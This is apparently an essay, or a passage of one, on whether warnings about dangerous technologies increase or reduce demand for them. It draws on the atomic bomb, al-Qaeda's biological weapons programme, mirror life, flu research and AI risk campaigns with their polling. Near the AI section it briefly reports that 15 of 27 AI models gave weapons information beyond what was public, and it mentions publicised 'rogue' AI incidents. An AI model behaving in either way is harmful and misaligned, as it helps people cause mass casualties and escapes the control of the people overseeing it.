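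Einstein's letter is a good example of how a government reacts when it learns that a terrible weapon may be possible and that an enemy may be working on it. However, it was not a demand-side measure that backfired, because Einstein wanted the government to do more.

Roosevelt reacted slowly. His unofficial adviser Alexander Sachs could not present the letter until 11 October. According to the US Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, the president was noncommittal that day and worried about the cost. He agreed over breakfast the next morning, believing that the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have such bombs. He appointed a Uranium Committee, whose first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for research at Columbia University. In April the committee decided to proceed only "a step or two at a time", according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. The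 historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that by early 1941 the committee thought atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon.

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, argued that Germany might be developing an atomic bomb, that no practical shelter could protect people from it, and that the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. They wanted Britain to start production as soon as possible, even if it did not intend to attack with the bomb.

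That spring the British government set up a group of scientists, codenamed the MAUD Committee, to study the question. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now expected that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It added that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon.

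Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, received a draft of the British report in July 1941. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* describes this as the turning point in the American effort. Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October and got permission to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. An American committee confirmed the main British conclusions in November and estimated that producing the uranium for bombs would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt gave his tentative approval on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. By the end of that year the Army was running the whole programme, now called the Manhattan Project.

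### How much the letter caused

Wellerstein thinks the United States might well have built the bomb at about the same time without the letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway. The British work supports this view, because the argument that eventually persuaded Bush did not depend on Einstein. Frisch and Peierls wrote that they knew of no one else with the same idea. The letter did give uranium research an official committee, which Bush took over in 1940, and this may have saved some time.

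The government is partly responsible for the letter's fame. After the war, officials enclosed it in many early copies of the Smyth Report, the official account of the project. Wellerstein suggests that this helped to justify the bomb, since few people would argue with a famous pacifist who had thought it necessary.

But the fear of Germany mattered much more than the letter, because physicists in two countries came to it separately. That fear already existed in 1939, when it led to a committee and a few thousand dollars. By the end of 1941 Bush was planning a programme that would cost thousands of times as much. By then, credible scientists were saying a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, and the war had come much closer. Roosevelt let Bush go ahead before Pearl Harbor, which suggests that the British findings had an effect of their own, but he approved construction only afterwards,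 so we can't fully separate the two causes.

The findings may also have increased demand in a third country. According to the Department of Energy, British discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the bomb programme.

### When the German threat ended

The warning about Germany turned out to be wrong. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, had joined the bomb project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that by late 1944 it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, John Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

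Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. The reason they most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. In his view these people were a minority, and most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work. He was recalling conversations from about forty years earlier, so his ranking of the reasons is rough.

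The project's leaders also saw the Soviet Union as an enemy. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

Other scientists stayed but tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, argued against a surprise attack on Japan in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They confirmed that fear of a German bomb had been the scientists' main motive and wrote that they had lived with this fear until the last day of the war in Europe, so the news that convinced Rotblat had either not reached them or not reassured them.

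Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, and then offering to renounce it. They thought that if the United States used it without warning, nobody would trust an American proposal to ban it, and an arms race would begin by the next morning. They also argued that if no agreement was possible, the United States should keep the bomb hidden for as long as it could, because other countries would join the race "only reluctantly" if they had to guess whether the weapon worked. They expected that proof a bomb was possible would create demand for it, much as the MAUD report had done in Washington.

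*The Manhattan Project*, an official history, says that a panel of scientists advising the government rejected a demonstration of the bomb because it thought no technical test would make Japan surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Einstein came to regret his letter, and Time reports that he told *Newsweek* in 1947 he would have acted differently if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. But the project no longer depended on the warning by the time anyone could correct it.

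### Al-Qaeda's "Yogurt" programme

Frisch and Peierls asked the British government to keep their memorandum secret because a rumour "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, described a similar effect in a message of 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the head of the group's military committee. A journalist found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion. The seller said they had been stolen from Atif's office.

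René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote Zawahiri's message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked biological weapons, dangerous as they were, until "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its constant worrying about how simple they were to produce. He also thought them no less destructive than nuclear weapons.

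Zawahiri and Atif started a programme codenamed "Yogurt" in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first scientist they recruited, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not get the materials he wanted and complained that he had too little money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. Sufaat then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the man he approached at a research institute there refused to cooperate, and Malaysian authorities arrested Sufaat that December.

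In *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, Sara Harmouch (2025) argues that the programme was more advanced than people remember. She says the two scientists obtained strains of anthrax and that only the invasion stopped them. Pita and Gunaratna report that the first scientist failed to get a dangerous strain, and leave open whether Sufaat did. Their account of the first scientist draws on his letters and interviews with intelligence officers who questioned him, which makes it the stronger evidence for those years. A US government commission did conclude in 2005 that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies first believed. Even so, as far as anyone knows, al-Qaeda never produced a usable biological weapon.

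### Did the warnings create the interest?

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, then the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of this moment allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. But Zawahiri's message does not name Cohen, and George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

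Al-Qaeda's leaders had wanted such weapons for years before the message. The group had a committee for them in the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. Harmouch writes that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during the 1990s. If that figure is right, the budget for "Yogurt" was less than 0.3 percent of what the group had spent on the uranium. At most, American warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to one more way of killing large numbers of people, which it already wanted to do.

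Zawahiri's message is also only one document. It was private, so he had no obvious reason to use the enemy's fears as propaganda. But he was recommending these weapons to a colleague, and it helped his case to say that the enemy feared them and thought them easy to make. The message is reasonable evidence that he noticed the warnings, but much weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would have ignored biological weapons without them.

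The claim that such weapons were easy to make was also misleading. Peter Bergen reviews terrorists' attempts to use chemical and biological weapons in CTC Sentinel (2026), the Combating Terrorism Center's journal. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, yet it killed 13 people in a crowded subway. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers said the blasts killed the victims, not the gas. The Islamic State could not build an effective programme even though it taxed a population larger than New York City's.

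Fear of these weapons did much more damage. The anthrax letters of October 2001 killed five people and convinced President Bush that terrorists were using weapons of mass destruction in the United States, although the FBI eventually blamed an American government researcher. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that did not exist. The case for war included a false warning that Saddam Hussein's government was allied with al-Qaeda. Bergen points out that the war helped bring former officials of that government together with al-Qaeda members, and that they then used crude chemical weapons.

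Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology could end this record of failure by lowering the technical barriers. He takes the danger more seriously because AI company leaders, rather than politicians, are raising it. He also cites a test in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information about such weapons beyond what was publicly available, as well as researchers who doubt that terrorists will give up simple methods that work. If the barriers do fall, defenders will need public warnings more than they did in 1997, but a reader like Zawahiri will also have better reason to seek the weapons those warnings describe.

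### What in a warning raises or lowers demand

A weapon's power attracts attention, and in Roussel and colleagues' race model it increases both the prize and the damage from a disaster. But power alone did not lead to much effort in 1939, when Roosevelt learned that one bomb might destroy a port. American demand grew after the MAUD Committee said that Britain could have a bomb within a few years, and Zawahiri was struck by how simple biological weapons were supposed to be. How easy a weapon is to make may therefore be the most dangerous thing to advertise, though two cases, one of them complicated by a world war, cannot settle this.

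News of a rival's progress can make a government want a weapon it would rather not use. Frisch and Peierls thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians, but urged Britain to build it as a counter-threat. Similar reasoning later led some people who feared AI to found AI companies. This reasoning probably mattered less to al-Qaeda, which was not racing anyone, although bin Laden claimed in November 2001 to have chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent".

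A warning should lower demand if it describes harm to the builder, but neither case tests this well. The civilian deaths that worried Frisch and Peierls would have been in enemy countries. Franck and colleagues warned that crowded American cities would be exposed to sudden attack once other countries had the bomb, but that harm was years away and depended on what those countries did, while the war with Japan was still going on. The South Korean experiments are better evidence because they described consequences that respondents could expect to suffer themselves.

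Doubts about whether a weapon will work can also lower demand. The Uranium Committee's doubts helped keep American spending low until 1941, but they were mistaken, and the MAUD report overcame them within months. Justified doubts deter for longer, and doubts about terrorists' chemical and biological weapons have mostly been justified. A defense secretary who wanted to discourage al-Qaeda in 1997 could truthfully have said that a rich cult with trained scientists had tried anthrax and failed. This would not have discouraged everyone. The poison ricin has a poor record as a weapon, yet CTC Sentinel describes would-be terrorists who tried to make it in 2003 and 2018, and another whom Indian police arrested in 2025. Nobody knows how many others dropped the idea, because people who lose interest in a weapon seldom come to police attention.

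It also matters who hears the warning. Einstein wrote to one president, while Cohen spoke on national television, where anyone could learn what Pentagon officials feared. Officials can brief hospitals and emergency planners without telling the public how easy an attack would be. But secrecy prevents people from objecting. Franck and colleagues expected Americans to support a ban on atomic weapons once they understood what the bombs could do, but in June 1945 hardly any Americans knew the bombs existed.

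## Biologists warned about their own research: mirror life and altered flu viruses

Franck and colleagues wrote their warning weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Several of them had hoped to make such bacteria but had given up the idea. Flu researchers, by contrast, paused their experiments for a year from January 2012 after critics said the work endangered the world, and then most of them wanted to resume.

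### What mirror life is and why scientists fear it

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each. The amino acids that make up proteins are left-handed, for example, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror organism would consist entirely of the opposite forms. The World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that no such organism could evolve from existing life, because evolution moves in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once. Somebody would have to make one in a laboratory.

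An immune system detects bacteria partly with molecules shaped to fit those on the bacteria, so it might not notice a mirror bacterium, or might respond too weakly to stop it multiplying. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it either. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world.

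Unlike mirror organisms, single mirror molecules cannot reproduce. Chemists already make them, and some could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. WHO does not regard them as a focus of concern.

### From a grant to a warning

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Virginia thinking of ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, remembers that everybody there "thought this was cool". They hoped to learn how cells work and how life began, and to use mirror microbes to make new drugs.

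Later that year the agency awarded about $4 million to a group that included Neal Devaraj, Farren Isaacs and Kate Adamala. The award record (National Science Foundation, 2019) describes future mirror cells as having "transformative potential in biotechnology, medicine, and industry". Chinese, German and European Union agencies also funded work on mirror biology.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that scientists had already warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. The American grant holders promised to "assess the risks and rewards of mirror life", according to UC San Diego's *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*. But Glass told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 workshop. He also said that the chemists making mirror molecules and the biologists building synthetic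 cells knew little about each other's progress, so neither group saw how close their combined work might bring them to a mirror cell.

People outside the field examined the risk more closely. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began to fund biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who became alarmed about mirror life. In February 2022 he explained his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, over dinner near Washington, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not find one, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he asked.

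Relman then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak and a group that included Adamala. In late 2023 and early 2024 they asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that cells have to detect an invader before the body makes antibodies. Glass heard the argument in early 2024, when Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy visited him. He said he began to feel ill as he realised that twenty years of his work might help somebody cause a catastrophe.

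Adamala told Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that her change of mind was "very gradual" and that nobody had simply ordered her to stop. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* dates her decision to 2023, the year before the warning.

The group briefed the White House, the United Nations, the British government and several research funders before publishing anything. The article appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Adamala, Devaraj and Isaacs were among its authors, most of whom had started as sceptics. Adamala and colleagues wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They wanted governments to ban research with that goal and funders to refuse to pay for it.

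Official bodies responded over the next fifteen months. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis and supported its key findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026 WHO described the possible harm as catastrophic but did not call for a ban. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, urged countries to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism.

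### How far the warning explains the decision

Adamala said in 2025 that the findings had led virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells to agree not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The same people were enthusiastic in 2019 and opposed by 2024, and in between nobody passed a law against the work, threatened them with sanctions or suffered an accident. This is therefore one of the clearest cases in which information about a risk led people to abandon a technology they had wanted.

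Some caution is still needed, partly because the accounts come from the scientists themselves, after they had become public advocates of stopping. The largest part of the American grant, $2.8 million for the University of California San Diego, ran from September 2019 to August 2023. It was ending at about the time Adamala changed her mind, so she and her colleagues mostly gave up the chance of future funding. Handing back a grant in its first year would have been a harder test. But they did ask funders to reject all such projects, which would be an odd request if they meant to apply again.

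The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have also announced that they will not pay for research aimed at mirror life. These are changes in policy, one step beyond changes in individual behaviour. We can learn almost nothing from the absence of any mirror bacterium, because most estimates put the ability to make one ten to thirty years away. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) still gave that range in November 2026.

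### Why these scientists were easier to persuade

There were few people to convince. One foundation could pay one biologist to investigate, and he could reach a leading microbiologist over dinner. Relman and his colleagues could then talk to the main researchers individually and answer their objections.

Those researchers were also at least a decade from making a mirror cell, so they had none to publish, patent or defend, and no competitor was about to overtake them. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that time. Few laboratories could raise that much, especially after the main funders had refused.

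A mirror bacterium would threaten its maker as much as anyone else, so a state could not use it against an enemy and expect its own people, crops and livestock to be safe. That danger would not deter someone who wants a worldwide catastrophe, which is one reason Adamala and colleagues also proposed supply-side measures, such as monitoring purchases of certain mirror molecules.

The small size of the prize probably mattered most. Mirror bacteria might manufacture mirror molecules for medicine, but WHO expects that improved chemical methods could supply enough of them. Otherwise, it sees few benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition. In Roussel and colleagues' race model, the winner's advantage from mirror life would be close to zero, so even a small risk of disaster would be reason enough to stop. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror life with nuclear weapons,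 which gave their owners a strategic advantage.

The scientists could also keep most of their work. Adamala and colleagues asked for no new restrictions on mirror molecules not meant for building an organism, and wanted most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author who runs a company that explores mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse.

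Agreement is much harder to reach when stopping means giving up more. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version might produce mirror drugs much more efficiently than chemists can. It would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Adamala would stop before making one, and Glass told Zadeh that a mirror ribosome would shorten the estimate of ten to thirty years. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade trying to make one. He thinks mirror life is far beyond present science and warns against hasty bans on the molecular work. Zhu may be right about the science, but it is telling that a prominent defender of this step would have to abandon a decade's work if it were banned. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may have a vested interest in protecting research that would make mirror bacteria possible.

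### The case against the alarm

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects mirror bacteria to do badly outside a laboratory because they would be adapted to food of the opposite handedness and would have to compete with natural organisms that could eat what was available. He told Ornes that mirror bacteria were "about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to the human race.

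Oehm replies to the claim that mirror bacteria would starve by pointing out that some common nutrients have no handedness, so the bacteria could live on those. They would grow more slowly than ordinary bacteria, but if few predators could kill them, their numbers could still rise exponentially. How well they would compete is still uncertain, and nobody can test it directly without making mirror bacteria.

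David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would escape the immune system. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argues that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He thinks drug-resistant germs and animal diseases that jump to humans are likely to be much more virulent than mirror bacteria.

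Adamala and colleagues cite other experiments, in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ireland reports computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work, but considers the evidence on the immune system less certain. WHO accepts that a few antibiotics should work and that scientists could develop new treatments, though probably not for every affected species. Perrin's argument is therefore more reassuring about hospital patients than about forests and wild animals.

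Esvelt told Ornes that nobody has yet seriously tried to refute the idea that mirror organisms might destroy all other life. That seems unfair to Perrin, who makes specific claims that experiments could check. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for such experiments, on condition that nobody makes a mirror bacterium or anything close to one.

Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, fears that talk of a hypothetical doomsday distracts from measurable threats. Ellington asks what useful discoveries people might prevent by worrying 25 years ahead, and points out that nobody would have wanted to stop the transistor because of social media. Ellington's objection is a serious one to restricting mirror molecules or ribosomes, but it is much weaker against a ban on building mirror bacteria, because neither he nor Perrin has named an important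 benefit that only the bacteria could provide. Someone who thinks the danger very unlikely can still agree there is little reason to take the risk.

### What remains unbanned

No international moratorium is in force, and UNESCO's committee can only recommend one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not at least declared a halt to research that leads directly to mirror life. He considers that "a simple ask". The British public funding agency UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse.

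In July 2026 BBC Science Focus reported that ideas under consideration for stronger rules included legal limits on how much mirror DNA companies may make and sell, and a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that outlaws such weapons. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group that was set to propose where governments should set limits.

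Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, wants "something with teeth". She thinks funders and academic publishers could stop legitimate work, since scientists need both. But a new researcher with a willing funder could still start the work, and scientists in 2040 will not be bound by what their predecessors were persuaded of in 2019.

### Flu researchers who went back to work

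Flu researchers had more to give up. By late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced altered bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. A US biosecurity advisory board asked both teams to leave details out of their papers.

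In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and their precautions, and did not say that it was too dangerous to continue. The advisory board later accepted revised versions of both papers, and journals published them. The researchers extended the pause, then ended it in January 2013 for countries whose governments allowed the work. They argued that they had a public health responsibility to resume because the results could help officials recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines.

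Critics thought safer experiments could provide much of this knowledge. The two sides' estimates of the risk also differed enormously, and nobody can check them by waiting for accidents. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of accidentally causing a pandemic. Fouchier replied that such an accident in his own laboratory should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower end of the critics' range is more than three million times his figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on accident records from other secure laboratories, while Fouchier argued that his extra precautions made those records a poor guide.

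Inglesby later helped write the warning about mirror life, so flu researchers and mirror biologists heard warnings from some of the same people. A flu pandemic would also endanger the scientists who caused it and their families. Shared danger was therefore not enough to persuade flu researchers who thought an accident almost impossible and the results valuable. These researchers already had viruses, staff, grants and reputations in the field, while the mirror biologists' work was still mostly at the planning stage.

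The US government then changed the payoffs. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more deadly or contagious. It lifted this pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of risky proposals. Lentzos told Zadeh that "a whole bunch of things got published" as soon as the pause ended, as if work had continued in the background. Some of it may have continued legally, because the pause covered only American government money and officials exempted several projects. By 2019 the government had approved new work by both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams, who still wanted to do the research after seven years of argument and interrupted funding had delayed it.

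American policy later became stricter. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The order also suspended federally funded work of this kind in the United States until officials wrote new rules, which were due within 120 days. That summer the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. Researchers who lose their funding may well stop, but that is no evidence that they now share the government's view of the risk.

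### What courses and seminars change

Most biologists never have a conversation like Relman's about their own project. Those who hear about misuse at all usually hear about it in a course or seminar. This teaching, called dual-use education, tells life scientists that other people could use their results to cause harm.

Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, two British academics, tested the idea in interactive seminars, first at British universities from about 2004 and later in more than a dozen countries. They described real experiments with worrying results and asked participants whether the scientists should have done or published them. In the early British seminars, they found little evidence that participants considered biological weapons a substantial threat or thought that research like the participants' own contributed to it. Few were familiar with the debates about dual-use research or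 with the Biological Weapons Convention.

Those findings are stronger evidence that scientists need education than that it works. The seminars revealed what scientists knew and how they argued, but were not designed to test whether anyone later chose a different experiment. Course organisers who measure effects have mostly used questionnaires before and after teaching, which can show a gain in knowledge or a change in attitude. To find out whether a course changes the research people choose, they would have to follow trained and untrained scientists for years and compare their projects, ideally after assigning people to the course at random. The well-known evaluations have not done this.

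In a survey published in 2009 by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, about 15 percent of the life scientists who answered said that worries about misuse had led them to change their work, although no rule required it. Some had avoided a project, ended a collaboration or held back results. But only about a fifth of the 10,000 recipients replied, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to do so. The survey also did not test whether a course had caused the changes.

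More recent discussions of mirror life show a similar gap. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials first thought self-regulation might be enough. After she and her colleagues took them through scenarios of how mirror life could come about, many judged existing controls insufficient. It is unclear how many of those whose attitudes changed then changed a policy.

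General awareness of mirror life remains low, even among people who work in synthetic biology. Zadeh reports that organisers of a large student competition in Paris in October 2025, ten months after the warning, polled the audience at the only talk on mirror life. Most had heard of the term briefly or not at all. Low awareness matters less for mirror life than it would for a technology that thousands of laboratories could build soon. For now, the few researchers with the skills to try most need to know, and Relman's group reached many of them directly.

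## Public warnings about AI and what people did next

Relman and his colleagues could talk directly to most of the people who might have made a mirror bacterium. Thousands of engineers at rich companies are working towards superintelligence, too many to talk to directly, so several organisations have warned the public in the hope that voters will press lawmakers to restrict the companies. Such a warning affects what gets built only if it changes people's opinions, then their votes or letters to lawmakers, and then the law.

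### The campaigns

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced such a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but it did not require them to give anything up.

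Later campaigns asked for more. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that nobody should build superintelligence. A month later, FLI organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

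ControlAI, a campaign group that started in Britain, has the most explicit plan for turning concern into law. Its *Superintelligent AI* explains that the group informs millions of people about the risk, helps tens of thousands write to their representatives, and briefs lawmakers, most of whom it believes have never heard of superintelligence. It has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. More than 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada support its campaign, and it credits the British support partly to thousands of messages from the public. But declaring support is easy for a lawmaker, and those who agreed to a briefing may already have been sympathetic.

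MIRI also addresses both the public and governments. Soares was still giving talks based on the book in 2026, and MIRI researchers wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence that relies on export controls for chips.

### How concern has changed since 2023

Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same year, 61 percent of Americans believed that AI posed risks to humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. These figures differ mainly because the questions did. People can easily agree that reducing the risk should be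 a priority without being very worried about it.

In another poll, run by Politico in September 2026, 63% of Americans thought that AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*; Common Dreams, 2026, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). "Terrified" in the first title seems too strong, since Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

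Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 percent of American adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Many people who worry about AI are therefore thinking mainly about misuse, while the campaigns concentrate on loss of control.

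Only polls that repeat the same question can show a trend, and two organisations have done this for years. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. It has hardly changed since, and was 52 percent again in June 2026.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on the subject, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts how many mention AI without prompting:

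| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

Concern grew after ChatGPT's release and the first open letter, but the two came too close together for these surveys to separate their effects. The figure rose by only three points between the Observatory's second and third surveys, the period in which the Center for AI Safety published its statement. With about 300 respondents per survey, that rise could be due to chance. The book and the Statement on Superintelligence may have contributed to the next increase, although that increase was measured over twenty months.

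The ten-point increase in 2026 is too large to be explained by chance alone. The Observatory tentatively attributes it to faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily publicized incidents with "rogue" AI systems. It calls its method rough, since some participants did not take every question seriously. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, so they may follow technology more closely than most people.

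### Why "slow" and "stop" get different answers

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded from a September 2026 poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Eight days earlier, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) had reported strong support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

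The apparent conflict between the two results depends largely on whether a poll lets people support both policies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. More than a third must therefore have supported both. Quinnipiac made people choose one of four options, and "slow down" beat "stop" by 17 points. Some of those who chose "slow down" would probably have accepted a stop if asked about that alone.

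The table compares these results with two other polls, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

| Source | Respondents | What they could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | YouGov poll, 2023 | A six-month pause | About 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
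| Balara | US registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Common Dreams | US voters, September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% in favour |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | One of four policies for AI companies | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | A judgement on the present pace | 64% too fast, about a quarter right, 8% too slow |

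A pause "until safety is proven" could last six months or for ever, and respondents can imagine whichever they prefer. Pollsters also tell them little about the drawbacks. In the South Korean surveys, support for a nuclear bomb fell when pollsters mentioned sanctions or the loss of American troops. Balara mentioned competition with China in its poll and still found four to one for caution, but it is easy to agree with being "careful". A harder test would be to ask supporters of a ban whether they would still want it if it delayed new medicines.

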